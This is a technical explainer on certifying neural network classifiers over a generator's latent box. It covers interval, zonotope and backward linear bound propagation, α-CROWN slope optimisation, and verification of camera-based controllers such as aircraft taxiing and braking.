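# Bounding a Generator and a Classifier as One Network: Robustness Certificates over a Latent Box

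## What does it mean to certify a classifier over a latent box?

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a given set, including those nobody has tested. Its best-studied subject is the image classifier, which takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the label. Small changes to an image can change its label, and a verifier is a program that tries to prove that none of the changes in a given set will do so.

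One way to define the set of images is to use a second network called a generator, which turns a few latent numbers into an image. A latent point is one choice of values for all these numbers. The decoder half of an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them) is one kind of generator.

A generator might add fog to a photograph of a stop sign, using one latent number to set how thick the fog is and another to set how quickly it thins towards the top of the frame. If each number can vary within its own interval, the permitted latent points fill a rectangle, and each point gives one foggy photograph. With three latent numbers the rectangle becomes a block, and the general term for any number of them is a box. Certifying the classifier over this latent box means proving that it returns "stop sign" for every photograph the generator can make from points in the box.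 In practice, latent numbers seldom have such clear meanings, because training determines what each one does, but the geometry is the same.

### The property and the program that checks it

Write G for the generator, f for the classifier, f_j for the score it gives to class j, and y for the correct class. The latent box B contains every point z = (z_1, …, z_k) whose coordinates satisfy l_i ≤ z_i ≤ u_i, where l_i and u_i are the ends of the i-th interval. The property to prove is:

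for every z in B and every class j other than y, f_y(G(z)) > f_j(G(z)).

The difference f_y(G(z)) − f_j(G(z)) is the margin against class j. A classifier with ten classes has nine margins, and it outputs label y everywhere in the box if the smallest value of each margin over the box is above zero by any amount.

The output of G is the input of f, so the two can run as one network that takes a latent point and returns class scores, with the image as an intermediate layer. The network can also compute the margins. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), which deals with the verification of deployed networks, appends a final layer that subtracts each class's score from the score of the correct class. Subtraction is linear, so the extra layer makes the problem no harder, and the question becomes whether certain outputs stay positive over a box of inputs.

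Verifiers usually check whether the box contains a counterexample, meaning a point where some rival class scores at least as high as the correct one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for verifiers that poses its problems in this form. A verifier proves the property by showing that no counterexample exists, refutes it by producing one, or stops without an answer.

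A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved does hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every problem. Soundness matters far more, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A sound but incomplete verifier is still useful, because an "unknown" wastes effort but doesn't mislead anyone. Many "unknowns" arise because verifiers save work by replacing the network with a simpler object, for instance through a linear relaxation of its activations. This object allows everything the real network can do and some things it cannot, so if the object is safe, the network is too. If the object is not safe, the violation may be spurious, meaning that it exists only in the simplification.

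Testing can't replace certification, because sampling latent points can refute the property but can't prove it. Even if a million sampled points all get the right label, a point between them could get the wrong one. Proof can require a lot of computation. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the verification problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every network, although verifiers have improved quickly in recent years.

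The definitions above treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step. When a margin is almost exactly zero, rounding can decide the outcome, and Ladner and colleagues concede that such borderline counterexamples can be valid or invalid depending on the numerical details of how the network runs. Their organisers fixed one software version and platform for checking counterexamples, so the verdicts are reproducible but still depend on that choice.

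### Why a ball of pixels will not do

Most published certificates cover a pixel-wise ball, the set of all images in which every pixel lies within ε of its value in the original photograph. This set is easy to write down and suits unstructured noise, but it is a very poor model of fog.

Let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and suppose fog averages each pixel with white. A black pixel then moves from 0 to 0.5, so a pixel-wise ball that contains the foggy photograph needs ε = 0.5. But a ball of that radius around any photograph also contains the uniform mid-grey image, since no pixel value is more than 0.5 from grey. The balls around two photographs with different labels would therefore share an image, and no classifier can give that image both labels. The property would be false for at least one of the photographs, however well the classifier handled fog. Rotation can require an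 even larger ball. Turning a handwritten digit by a few degrees can move the edge of a stroke onto blank paper, which changes some pixels by nearly 1, and a ball of radius 1 contains every image.

The ball lets every pixel change independently, but fog and rotation change pixels together. A set of images that vary only in these ways has few dimensions. In two standard test collections, MNIST's handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs have 3,072 pixel values each. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses generators with eight latent numbers for both.

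Some changes to an image, such as rotation, can be described by a formula instead of a generator, and other verification methods use that formula. Snow and many other changes in outdoor images have no such formula. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (2023) gives changes of pose, viewpoint and occlusion as examples that are hard to define efficiently in mathematical terms but that a generative model can learn from data.

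### Learning the set from pairs of images

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) shows how to learn a perturbation set from pairs of images, one clean and one perturbed, such as the same scene under two kinds of lighting. The method doesn't need a description of the perturbation.

They train a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts. An encoder takes the clean and perturbed images of a pair and returns a probability distribution over latent points. A second network, the prior, takes only the clean image and also returns a distribution over latent points. The generator takes the clean image and a latent point and is trained to reconstruct the perturbed image. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any gap between the encoder's distribution and the prior's, so that latent points likely under the prior come to represent realistic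 perturbations. After training, the encoder is no longer needed. The generator G is kept, along with the mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) that the prior gives for every latent coordinate of each clean image x.

The learned perturbation set of x, in the notation of Wu and colleagues, is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where the product zσ(x) multiplies coordinate by coordinate and δ is the latent radius. In words: start from the prior's mean for this photograph, move away from it by at most δ in units of the prior's standard deviation, and collect all the images that result.

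Although x appears three times in the formula, it does not vary. A certificate concerns one photograph, so x is fixed, μ(x) and σ(x) are constants, and z is the only unknown. The algebra of the generator's first layer makes this concrete. Split that layer's weights into a part W_x that multiplies the image and a part W_z that multiplies the latent point, with b for the constant term. The layer computes

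W_x x + W_z(μ(x) + zσ(x)) + b,

and everything here except the term W_z(zσ(x)) is a number known in advance. The 784 pixels of the clean digit collapse into the layer's constant term, and a network with eight inputs is left. The next photograph has a different constant term and different standard deviations, so it needs a proof of its own.

The set of permitted z is a box if ‖z‖ is the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value among the coordinates. Then ‖z‖ ≤ δ means that each z_i lies between −δ and δ. In the generator's own latent space, the i-th side of the box runs from μ_i(x) − δσ_i(x) to μ_i(x) + δσ_i(x). Wong and Kolter use the Euclidean norm, which gives a round ball. Wu and colleagues don't specify the norm, but their method requires linear constraints on the inputs. A box needs only two such constraints per coordinate, while a round ball would need infinitely many, so the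 box is the natural reading.

A box of radius δ contains the round ball of radius δ, so a proof for the box also covers the ball. But in eight dimensions, the corners of the box are √8 ≈ 2.8 times as far from the centre as its faces are, so a counterexample near a corner does not settle whether the ball is safe.

### What the latent radius measures

δ limits how far a latent coordinate can move as a multiple of its standard deviation under the prior, so it doesn't measure an amount of fog. If the prior gives a coordinate a standard deviation of 0.5 for one photograph and 2 for another, then with δ = 0.1 the coordinate can move by 0.05 either way in the first case and by 0.2 in the second. Wu and colleagues point out that different images, and different generators, therefore have different relative radii. Even equal movements in latent space need not change the picture equally, because their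 effect depends on the generator.

Comparisons between generators are even weaker. Wu and colleagues trained their rotation generator on digits turned by −60 to 60 degrees. A generator trained on turns of up to 10 degrees would have a much smaller range of rotations to spread over its latent space, so the same δ would usually correspond to a smaller turn. Similarly, a certified radius of 0.2 for brightness and 0.1 for shear (a slanting distortion) does not show that a classifier is more robust to changes in brightness. Comparisons are safe when the image and the generator stay the same and only the verifier or the classifier changes.

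A radius has some meaning when we know where real perturbations fall. Wong and Kolter encoded real perturbed images for their generator of CIFAR-10 corruptions, which covers blur, weather and digital artefacts, and found the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles at Euclidean radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2. A certificate at radius 3.9 for that generator would extend as far as the median corruption. Interpreting the same radius for another generator would require that generator's own percentiles.

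A pixel-wise ball is centred on the clean photograph, but a learned perturbation set is centred on G(x, μ(x)), the photograph under roughly average fog, and need not contain the clean photograph at all. Wu and colleagues trained their shear generator on shear strengths from 0.2 to 1.0, so its target was never an unsheared digit. A small δ there means a narrow range around a typical shear rather than a slight shear.

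### From lane markers to distribution shifts

The idea of verifying a network through a generator came from people who wanted guarantees about scenes. In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) studied a network that estimates a vehicle's distance to a lane marker from a camera image. Because the network outputs a distance rather than a label, the property to verify was that its estimate lay within 0.25 metres of the truth. They trained a decoder to draw a 16 × 16 image from the vehicle's distance to the line and its angle, then joined the decoder to the estimator. The decoder takes no photograph as input, so a box in its input space describes a range of physical situations, whereas a learned perturbation set describes variations on one picture.

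Fijalkow and Gupta, whom Serrano and colleagues cite, had already put a generative model in front of an image classifier, but they looked for failures by random sampling. Serrano and colleagues used a solver that checks whole boxes. They divided their region into 400 cells and ran the solver on each. It proved 218 cells correct, found counterexamples in 56 and was inconclusive on the remaining 126. The run took about 208 hours, even though the networks are tiny by current standards. In a second experiment, they added a learned latent number that controlled a break in the painted line, which brought the set-up closer to the fog example.

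Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the approach to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera. Their generator draws an 8 × 16 image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two latent numbers for whatever else varies in the view, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. Joining the generator to the controller reduced the problem from 128 pixel inputs to four inputs. Because the proof covered the range of steering commands possible in each cell of the aircraft's state space, they could track which cells the aircraft might reach over time. They proved that from a large region of starting states the aircraft stays on the runway, and that from anywhere on it with a heading error under 10 degrees the aircraft settles near the centre within 16 seconds.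 To do this, they had to distil a good convolutional generator into a plainer network with piecewise-linear activations, the kind that most verifiers of the time accepted. They also mention work by Mirman and colleagues, who had certified a face classifier over line segments in a generator's latent space, which are about the simplest latent sets.

In 2022, Wu and colleagues combined these approaches. They took Wong and Kolter's learned perturbation set, put a classifier after the generator, and tried to prove that the label stays the same across the whole set. Wong and Kolter had certified their own models by randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly disturbed copies of an input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, whereas Wu and colleagues' proofs hold with certainty. Wu and colleagues also kept the sigmoid functions common in the output layers of image generators,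 and devised a refinement method to handle them. Serrano's solver had been slow on these functions, and Katz's pipeline had needed a substitute network.

The 2026 competition still uses composed networks as test problems. Ladner and colleagues list one from the Wu group, a shear generator followed by an MNIST classifier. Another problem reuses the runway network of Katz and colleagues, and a third joins an image generator to a network that must recover the distance the generator received as input.

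### Which images the proof covers

A proof over a latent box covers only the images that the generator produces from that box. Serrano and colleagues call this correctness "modulo the learned decoder". Taken literally, the restriction is severe, because the images generated from eight latent numbers form a very thin set among all 784-pixel images, and a real sheared digit will almost never lie exactly in it. One can hope that the real image lies close to a generated one, but this has to be measured.

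Katz and colleagues used the verifier to measure how much of the real variety the generator captures. For each training image, they searched the generator's whole input range for the nearest image it could produce and recorded the distance. The share of training images within a chosen distance is a kind of recall. They used this measure to identify a bad generator whose images left out large parts of the runway's centreline dashes. A controller certified with that generator would have had a valid proof, but about images that don't match the real runway.

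Wong and Kolter address the same question by proving that, if training brings the autoencoder's loss low enough, some latent point within a bounded radius reproduces the perturbed image to within a bounded error. Wu and colleagues rely on this result but warn that its conditions may fail in practice. They suggest that people inspect the generated images as part of verification.

A generator can also err by producing unrealistic images. When Katz and colleagues analysed their first verification results, they found that their generator often drew odd artefacts near the edges of its latent range, so they cut the range of each latent number from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8. Over the full range, a verifier may report failures on images no camera would record. Researchers therefore need to run a latent counterexample through the generator and inspect the image before they blame the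 classifier. The classifier is at fault if the image shows a plausible foggy stop sign, but if it shows a smear, the generator needs more training data in that region.

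## How are bounds carried through the generator and the classifier together?

To prove that a label holds over a latent box, a verifier needs a positive lower bound on each margin over the whole box. Bound propagation computes a lower bound layer by layer. The result is usually below the true minimum, and if it is too far below, it can be negative even though the margin is always positive, in which case the proof fails.

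The main methods are intervals, zonotopes and backward linear bounds, which differ in how much of each neuron's dependence on the latent point they preserve. This matters a lot in a composed network, where the pixels vary together because they all depend on the same few latent numbers.

### Intervals

Interval propagation stores the lowest and highest values each neuron might take. It starts from the sides of the latent box and works forward. Suppose a neuron computes w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b, and each x_i lies between l_i and u_i. The lowest possible value uses l_i wherever the weight w_i is positive and u_i wherever it is negative. The highest value uses the opposite ends. A ReLU, the activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

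These rules are exact if the x_i vary independently, but in a generator they don't. Take a single latent number z between −0.5 and 0.5, and a generator that draws two pixels:

p_1 = 0.5 + z and p_2 = 0.5 − z.

Suppose a generator produces two pixels, p_1 and p_2, that always add up to 1, and the classifier's margin is p_1 + p_2 − 0.8. The margin is then 0.2 at every latent point, so the label never changes. Interval propagation bounds each pixel separately between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound on the margin of 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. That would be the margin of an image with two black pixels, which this generator cannot produce.

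The error comes from combining the pixel intervals as if the pixels were unrelated. Each interval is already as narrow as possible, because each pixel does reach both 0 and 1. The error grows with the number of pixels. If half the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit followed the formula for p_1 and half the formula for p_2, their sum would always be 392, but the intervals would allow any sum from 0 to 784.

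### Zonotopes

A zonotope preserves the connection by storing a formula for each neuron instead of two numbers. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, built a verifier called DeepZ on this idea. It writes each neuron's value as

c_0 + c_1ε_1 + … + c_pε_p,

where each ε_i is a "noise symbol" that can take any value from −1 to 1. All the neurons share the same symbols, so the formulas show when two neurons depend on the same thing. The lowest value of a formula is c_0 minus the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients, and the highest is c_0 plus that sum. A latent box needs one symbol per coordinate.

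In the two-pixel example, z = 0.5ε, so the pixels are 0.5 + 0.5ε and 0.5 − 0.5ε. When the classifier adds them, ε cancels and the margin is exactly 0.2. The same happens in larger networks, because weighted sums of such formulas are formulas of the same kind. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, state generally that zonotopes pass through affine layers (those that only multiply by weights and add constants) without any loss.

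The loss occurs at unstable ReLUs. If the input t of a ReLU is never negative over the box, the ReLU does nothing, and if t is never positive, the output is zero. Both cases are exact. If t ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the graph of the ReLU has a bend that no such formula can follow, and DeepZ replaces the output with

λt + μ + με_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

This describes a strip between two parallel lines of slope λ. The lower line passes through the origin, the upper line is 2μ above it, and the output can lie anywhere between them, depending on the new noise symbol. Singh and colleagues proved that no other strip of this kind has a smaller area. For t between −1 and 1, the formula gives 0.5t + 0.25 + 0.25ε_new. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) works through the same case and notes that the strip contains negative values,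 which a ReLU never outputs and which plain intervals would exclude.

Every unstable ReLU adds a symbol, and the number of symbols determines how much computation the analysis needs. For a generator with eight latent numbers, DeepZ would start with eight symbols, whereas a pixel-wise ball around an MNIST digit needs 784. But a wide latent box makes many ReLUs unstable, so the number of symbols can grow quickly through the generator. Singh and colleagues saw this effect with pixel-wise balls, which took longer to analyse at larger radii.

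### Backward linear bounds

Backward methods start with the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. They rewrite those neurons in terms of the layer before, and repeat this until the only variables left are the latent numbers. The best known are CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced, and DeepPoly, an equivalent analysis from the same period.

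Rewriting through an affine layer is plain substitution and loses nothing. An unstable ReLU needs a linear relaxation, which here consists of two straight lines:

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ (u/(u − l))(t − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) notes that this is the best possible linear upper bound, but that no single lower line is best. Any line through the origin with a slope α from 0 to 1 is a valid lower bound. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the two lines.

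The sign of each coefficient determines which line to use. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out the step in detail. Suppose the verifier has already shown that

margin ≥ c_1ReLU(t_1) + … + c_nReLU(t_n) + d.

Where c_j is positive, a smaller ReLU value makes the right-hand side smaller, so the verifier replaces the ReLU with its lower line, α_jt_j. Where c_j is negative, it uses the upper line. The inequality still holds, and no ReLUs remain in it. Each t_j is a weighted sum of the neurons one layer further back, so the verifier substitutes those sums, combines the terms for each neuron, and repeats the step.

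In a composed network, the image is just one more layer on this route. Once the substitution has passed through the classifier, the formula has one coefficient for each pixel. The verifier doesn't turn it into a number at that point, but replaces each pixel with its formula from the generator and carries on. It ends with

margin ≥ a_1z_1 + … + a_kz_k + d,

which holds at every point in the latent box. The smallest value of the right-hand side is easy to find, because each coordinate can be set separately: z_i takes its lowest value if a_i is positive and its highest if a_i is negative. For a learned perturbation set in which every z_i lies between −δ and δ, the result is

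d − δ(|a_1| + … + |a_k|).

Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) give the general version of this formula in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*. For a Euclidean ball, the term to subtract is δ times the square root of a_1² + … + a_k². Backward bounds can therefore certify the round sets that Wong and Kolter used, without first enclosing them in a box. With eight latent numbers, the subtracted term is up to √8 times smaller than it would be for the box.

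The two-pixel example takes only one substitution. In terms of the pixels, the formula is p_1 + p_2 − 0.8. Substituting p_1 = 0.5 + z and p_2 = 0.5 − z makes the coefficient of z 1 − 1 = 0 and leaves the constant 0.2, which is the exact answer.

### Where a box between the networks goes wrong

A verifier can handle a composed network in two stages. It first finds an interval for each pixel of the generator's output, then passes the resulting box of images to an ordinary classifier verifier. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a general form of this shortcut, in which a verifier that has numerical bounds on a hidden layer treats that layer as the input and ignores everything before it. The second stage then works on a shorter network, and the same box of images can be reused for several classifiers.

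The two-pixel example shows what this loses. The box of images contains every combination of p_1 and p_2 between 0 and 1, including the one where both are black. A complete verifier given that box would correctly find that the classifier fails on it, but the counterexample is spurious because the generator's pixels always add up to 1. More computation in the second stage could not fix this, because the box leaves out that constraint.

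Joint bounding avoids this by keeping the pixels as functions of z. It still uses intervals inside the network, because the verifier needs l and u to draw the two lines for an unstable ReLU. But these intervals only determine where the lines go. The verifier still traces the formula for the margin back to z, so correlated pixels can cancel. Loose intervals can weaken the bound, since they spread the lines further apart and can make a stable ReLU look unstable, but the verifier still tracks how the pixels depend on z.

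A box loses nothing if there is only one pixel or if the pixels vary independently. Pixels are unlikely to vary independently when hundreds of them depend on the same eight latent numbers.

### Choosing the slopes

The two-pixel generator has no ReLUs, so it can't show how much the relaxation matters. For that, let z range from −1 to 1 and let the generator draw a single pixel,

p = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

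Suppose p = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), where z lies between −1 and 1, and the margin is 1.2 − p. One of the two terms is always zero and the other equals |z|, so p runs from 0 to 1 and the margin's true minimum is 0.2. Interval propagation bounds each ReLU separately between 0 and 1, so it allows p to reach 2 and gives a lower bound of −0.8. The linear method replaces each ReLU with its upper line, because both have negative coefficients in the margin. These lines are 0.5(z + 1) and 0.5(−z + 1), which add up to 1 for every z, so the lower bound is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, which is exact.

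Now suppose the margin is p + 0.1, with a true minimum of 0.1 at z = 0. The coefficients are positive, so the lower lines apply, and their slopes are free. With slopes α_1 and α_2, the lines are α_1z and −α_2z, and

margin ≥ (α_1 − α_2)z + 0.1.

The smallest value over the box is 0.1 − |α_1 − α_2|. Equal slopes give 0.1, the exact minimum. Slopes of 1 and 0 give −0.9, which is too low to certify robustness, even though each line is a valid bound on its own ReLU.

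Interval propagation also gives 0.1 in this case, since neither ReLU's output can be negative. So a joint linear bound with badly chosen slopes can be looser than the cruder method, and looser than putting a box around the pixel. The joint linear bound and the interval bound are both valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the higher one.

CROWN's rule happens to succeed here, because l and u have the same size and both slopes become 1. It fails if the box shrinks slightly, to z between −1 and 0.9. The first ReLU's input now reaches further below zero than above it, so its slope is 0, while the second ReLU's slope is still 1. The bound becomes 0.1 − z, which falls to −0.8 at z = 0.9, although the true minimum is still 0.1. DeepZ's parallel lines have slopes of about 0.47 and 0.53 and give a bound of about 0.05, which is enough for a proof. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier* attributes the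 tighter results of CROWN and DeepPoly, compared with DeepZ, to their adaptive slopes, but a rule that sets each neuron's slope separately can't ensure that the slopes together give a tight bound.

α-CROWN addresses this by treating the slopes as variables. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, write the problem as

max over α of (min over z of L(z, α)),

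where L is the linear lower bound that the backward pass produces. The inner minimum has the simple formula given above, so only the slopes remain to be optimised. Each iteration runs the backward pass with the current slopes, works out how the final bound would change if each slope changed slightly, and moves every slope in the direction that raises the bound. Any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the nearest end.

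One iteration is enough for the shrunken box. The slopes start at 0 and 1, and the worst point is z = 0.9. Increasing α_1 raises the bound at a rate of 0.9, and increasing α_2 lowers it at the same rate. With a step size of 0.5, the slopes move to 0.45 and 0.55. The bound rises from −0.8 to 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01, which proves the margin is positive. A second step of the same size would overshoot, moving the slopes to 0.9 and 0.1 and lowering the bound to −0.7. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, limits overshooting by reducing its step size after each iteration.

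The verifier can stop at any iteration because every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one because the problem is not convex. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the established implementation of α-CROWN, on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The two programs sometimes produced different slopes, and Luna's output intervals were about 2% narrower on average. The verifier can adjust only the lower line for ReLUs, but it can adjust both lines for sigmoid and tanh activations.

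The intervals of the hidden neurons depend on slopes too, because a verifier can find l and u for a hidden neuron by starting a backward pass from that neuron. Luna gives each of these passes its own slopes and adjusts all of them to improve the final bound. This can widen some hidden intervals, because the objective doesn't include their width, so Luna keeps the narrowest interval it has found for each hidden neuron.

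### The cost of few inputs and many neurons

A single backward pass takes little compute. Li and colleagues compare its running time to that of an ordinary gradient computation in neural network training. The margin is one quantity, so the pass carries only one row of coefficients from layer to layer.

Most of the computation goes into bounding the hidden neurons. To get the tightest lines, a verifier runs a backward pass from every unstable neuron, and it must finish one layer before starting the next. In Song and colleagues' formulas, bounding a layer of m neurons requires m rows of coefficients, and when the pass reaches an earlier layer of n neurons, each row has n entries. A convolutional layer with 32 channels of 32 × 32 values has 32,768 neurons. If all of them are unstable and the rows are dense, a pass from one such layer to another needs more than a billion coefficients, which fill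 about 4 gigabytes at four bytes each. The number of latent coordinates affects only the last substitution, so replacing 3,072 pixel inputs with eight latent numbers saves very little computation, while the generator adds layers of neurons that also need bounds.

*Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) attributes part of this computation to using different slopes for the upper and lower lines. If the slopes are equal, all the neurons in a layer can share one matrix product. If they differ, the line to use depends on which neuron the pass started from, so each neuron needs its own copy of the calculation. α-CROWN repeats the whole analysis at every iteration.

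Several methods reduce the computation. Luna first computes quick interval bounds, then runs backward passes only for neurons that these bounds leave unstable. It can also use interval bounds for all hidden neurons and run a backward pass only for the margin, which is much faster but less precise. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) proposes going back only a few layers, then substituting linear functions of the input that the verifier has already computed. In the most extreme version, each pass goes back one layer, and every neuron has a lower and an upper linear function of the input.

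Only this last version benefits from a small latent space. With eight latent numbers, each function has nine coefficients, so the layer of 32,768 neurons needs about 590,000 numbers instead of a billion. But it can lose correlations that a full backward pass keeps. Suppose z lies between −1 and 1, h = ReLU(z), and the generator outputs the pixels p_1 = h and p_2 = 1 − h. The pixels always sum to 1, so a margin of p_1 + p_2 − 0.8 is always 0.2. A full backward pass adds the two coefficients of h before relaxing the ReLU. They cancel, so the bound is exactly 0.2. If the verifier stores linear functions for each pixel, it has to use the lower line of h for one pixel and the upper line for the other, and its best possible bound is −0.3. DeepZ also gets 0.2, because both pixels contain the same noise symbol, which cancels.

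LeCates and Wu timed Luna and auto_LiRPA running 20 iterations of α-CROWN on classifiers of small colour photographs with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. On a data-centre GPU, Luna took 13 seconds per problem on average and auto_LiRPA took 25. On ordinary processors, with a limit of 300 seconds, Luna finished 170 of the 200 problems and auto_LiRPA finished 100. These networks had no generator in front of them, and the times are for a single round of bounds. If the bounds are too loose, the latent box can be cut into smaller boxes, but each one needs its own round.

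All the formulas so far assume exact arithmetic. DeepZ allows for rounding by storing each coefficient as a tiny interval and rounding its ends outwards. Luna doesn't, and LeCates and Wu state that its guarantees hold only up to rounding errors, as is usual for the leading verifiers. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) checks interval and CROWN-style bounds inside the proof assistant Lean, so there is no need to trust the program that produced them, though guarantees proved over the real numbers still hold only up to rounding errors.

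### Evidence from camera-based control

The toy examples show that boxes can make a proof fail, but not how often this matters in a realistic system. The best evidence comes from control, where a network's output affects its next camera image. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) revisited Katz and colleagues' aircraft-taxiing problem and measured how much precision the earlier method had lost.

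That method already joined the generator to the controller, so it didn't put a box around the pixels. It introduced a box one step later, after the verifier had found an interval of steering commands for a cell. A separate calculation then worked out where the aircraft might go next, as if any position in the cell could occur with any command in the interval.

In a simplified version, the heading error is between −1 and 1 degrees and the controller always corrects half of it, so the next error is between −0.5 and 0.5 degrees. A verifier that boxes the command keeps only the correction's range, −0.5 to 0.5 degrees, and not how it depends on the error. Its bounds therefore include the case where an aircraft that is 1 degree off is steered another half degree the wrong way. The range for the next error becomes −1.5 to 1.5 degrees, so the verifier can't rule out that the error grows, even though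 the controller halves it at every step.

Cai and colleagues added the aircraft's equations of motion to the generator and controller, so that the analysis ran from the current state to the next without a box around the command. They also unrolled the loop, joining two steps of generator, controller and motion into one calculation. Without unrolling, the method has to cover the possible states with whole grid cells after every step, which adds states the aircraft can't reach.

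They compared the methods by counting the cells the aircraft might still occupy once the analysis had converged. The earlier method left 661 cells. Adding the equations of motion reduced this to 383, and unrolling two steps reduced it to 240, so the earlier method's set was 175% larger than the best one. All three methods proved that the aircraft ends up near the centre of the runway, so the extra precision here narrowed the set of possible cells without proving a new property.

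The taxiing result supports preserving dependencies, but it doesn't test backward linear bounds. Cai and colleagues first tried to add the equations of motion as an extra network layer and run α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines α-CROWN with branch and bound. This failed because the equations contain a tangent, which is unbounded near 90 degrees, and the initial bounds on the steering angle were loose enough to reach 90 degrees. They therefore switched to nnenum, which computes the exact outputs of a ReLU network and how they depend on its inputs. The drop from 661 to 383 doesn't measure the effect of the command box alone, because the new method also replaced the rectangle around the next states with a more flexible shape.

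Their second case, a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, did use α,β-CROWN. The generator and controller were convolutional networks, and the equations of motion were linear, so they could form a final layer without difficulty. Cai and colleagues divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and asked from which cells the car would certainly stop in time. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 of them. With the controller acting 20 times a second, the results for the rest depended heavily on unrolling:

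| Steps analysed together | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 384 |
| 3 | 2,669 |

The one-step analysis couldn't prove that even a nearly stationary car 60 metres from the obstacle was safe. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance, and a car in the slowest cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. Some of those cars cross into the next cell, so the analysis has to treat that whole cell as reachable. After enough steps, the reachable cells extend to the obstacle. Cai and colleagues conclude that the earlier method would also fail because it is less precise than their one-step version, but they don't report running it on this problem.

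In the braking case, therefore, the harm comes from repeated boxing over time rather than from a box around the pixels or the command. Results for a slower controller confirm this, because it needs fewer steps to cover the same period. At 20 actions a second, 38.7% of the cells remained undecided after three-step analysis. At 10 a second, only 7.4% did, although the slower controller drove slightly worse and the number of cells with simulated collisions rose by 1.7%. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes the same trade-off for the taxiing aircraft, where more frequent control usually improves the steering but shrinks the region that a verifier can prove safe.

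Each extra unrolled step adds another copy of both the generator and the controller, plus another set of latent numbers. Cai and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN became too slow to go beyond three steps in the braking problem.

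## Why do deep generators and transposed convolutions make the bounds loose?

Many image generators start from a small grid of values and enlarge it through a series of layers called transposed convolutions. A backward pass loses precision at the ReLUs between these layers, but not at the layers themselves, because they are affine. Each enlargement usually adds neurons, so a deep generator can put tens of thousands of ReLUs between the latent box and the classifier.

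### How the error builds up

The upper line that replaces an unstable ReLU with input between l and u is furthest from the true function at zero, where it is too high by −ul/(u − l). This error is 0.5 for an input between −1 and 1, and 1 for an input between −2 and 2, so a ReLU adds more error when its input has a wider range. Errors from earlier layers widen the ranges computed for later ones, which can also make a stable ReLU look unstable.

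For example, let z lie between −1 and 1, and suppose a neuron computes

t = ReLU(z) − 0.5z + 0.1.

The first two terms sum to 0.5|z|, so t lies between 0.1 and 0.6, and a ReLU applied to t would change nothing. But CROWN's rule gives the first ReLU a lower line of slope 1, so the lower bound on t becomes 0.5z + 0.1, which is −0.4 at z = −1. The verifier therefore treats the second ReLU as unstable and relaxes it too. The new upper line allows an output of 0.3 when t is 0.1, although the true output is 0.1.

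A slope of 0.5 would have kept the second ReLU stable, and α-CROWN can search for such slopes. But it has to do so for every hidden neuron, and any remaining error widens the ranges in the next layer. In a composed network the generator's ReLUs come first, so their errors can affect the rest of the generator and the whole classifier. Later weights multiply these errors, so a layer with small weights shrinks them.

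Intervals can widen with depth even in a network that has no ReLUs. Suppose two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, and every layer rotates the point they define by 45 degrees. Eight layers return each point to where it started, so the true range is still −1 to 1. Interval propagation encloses the rotated box in a new upright box at every layer, which multiplies the width by √2, so after eight layers it gives −16 to 16. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that layer-by-layer intervals can grow exponentially with depth while the true range stays the same. Backward bounds would be exact here because they combine the eight rotations before computing any range.

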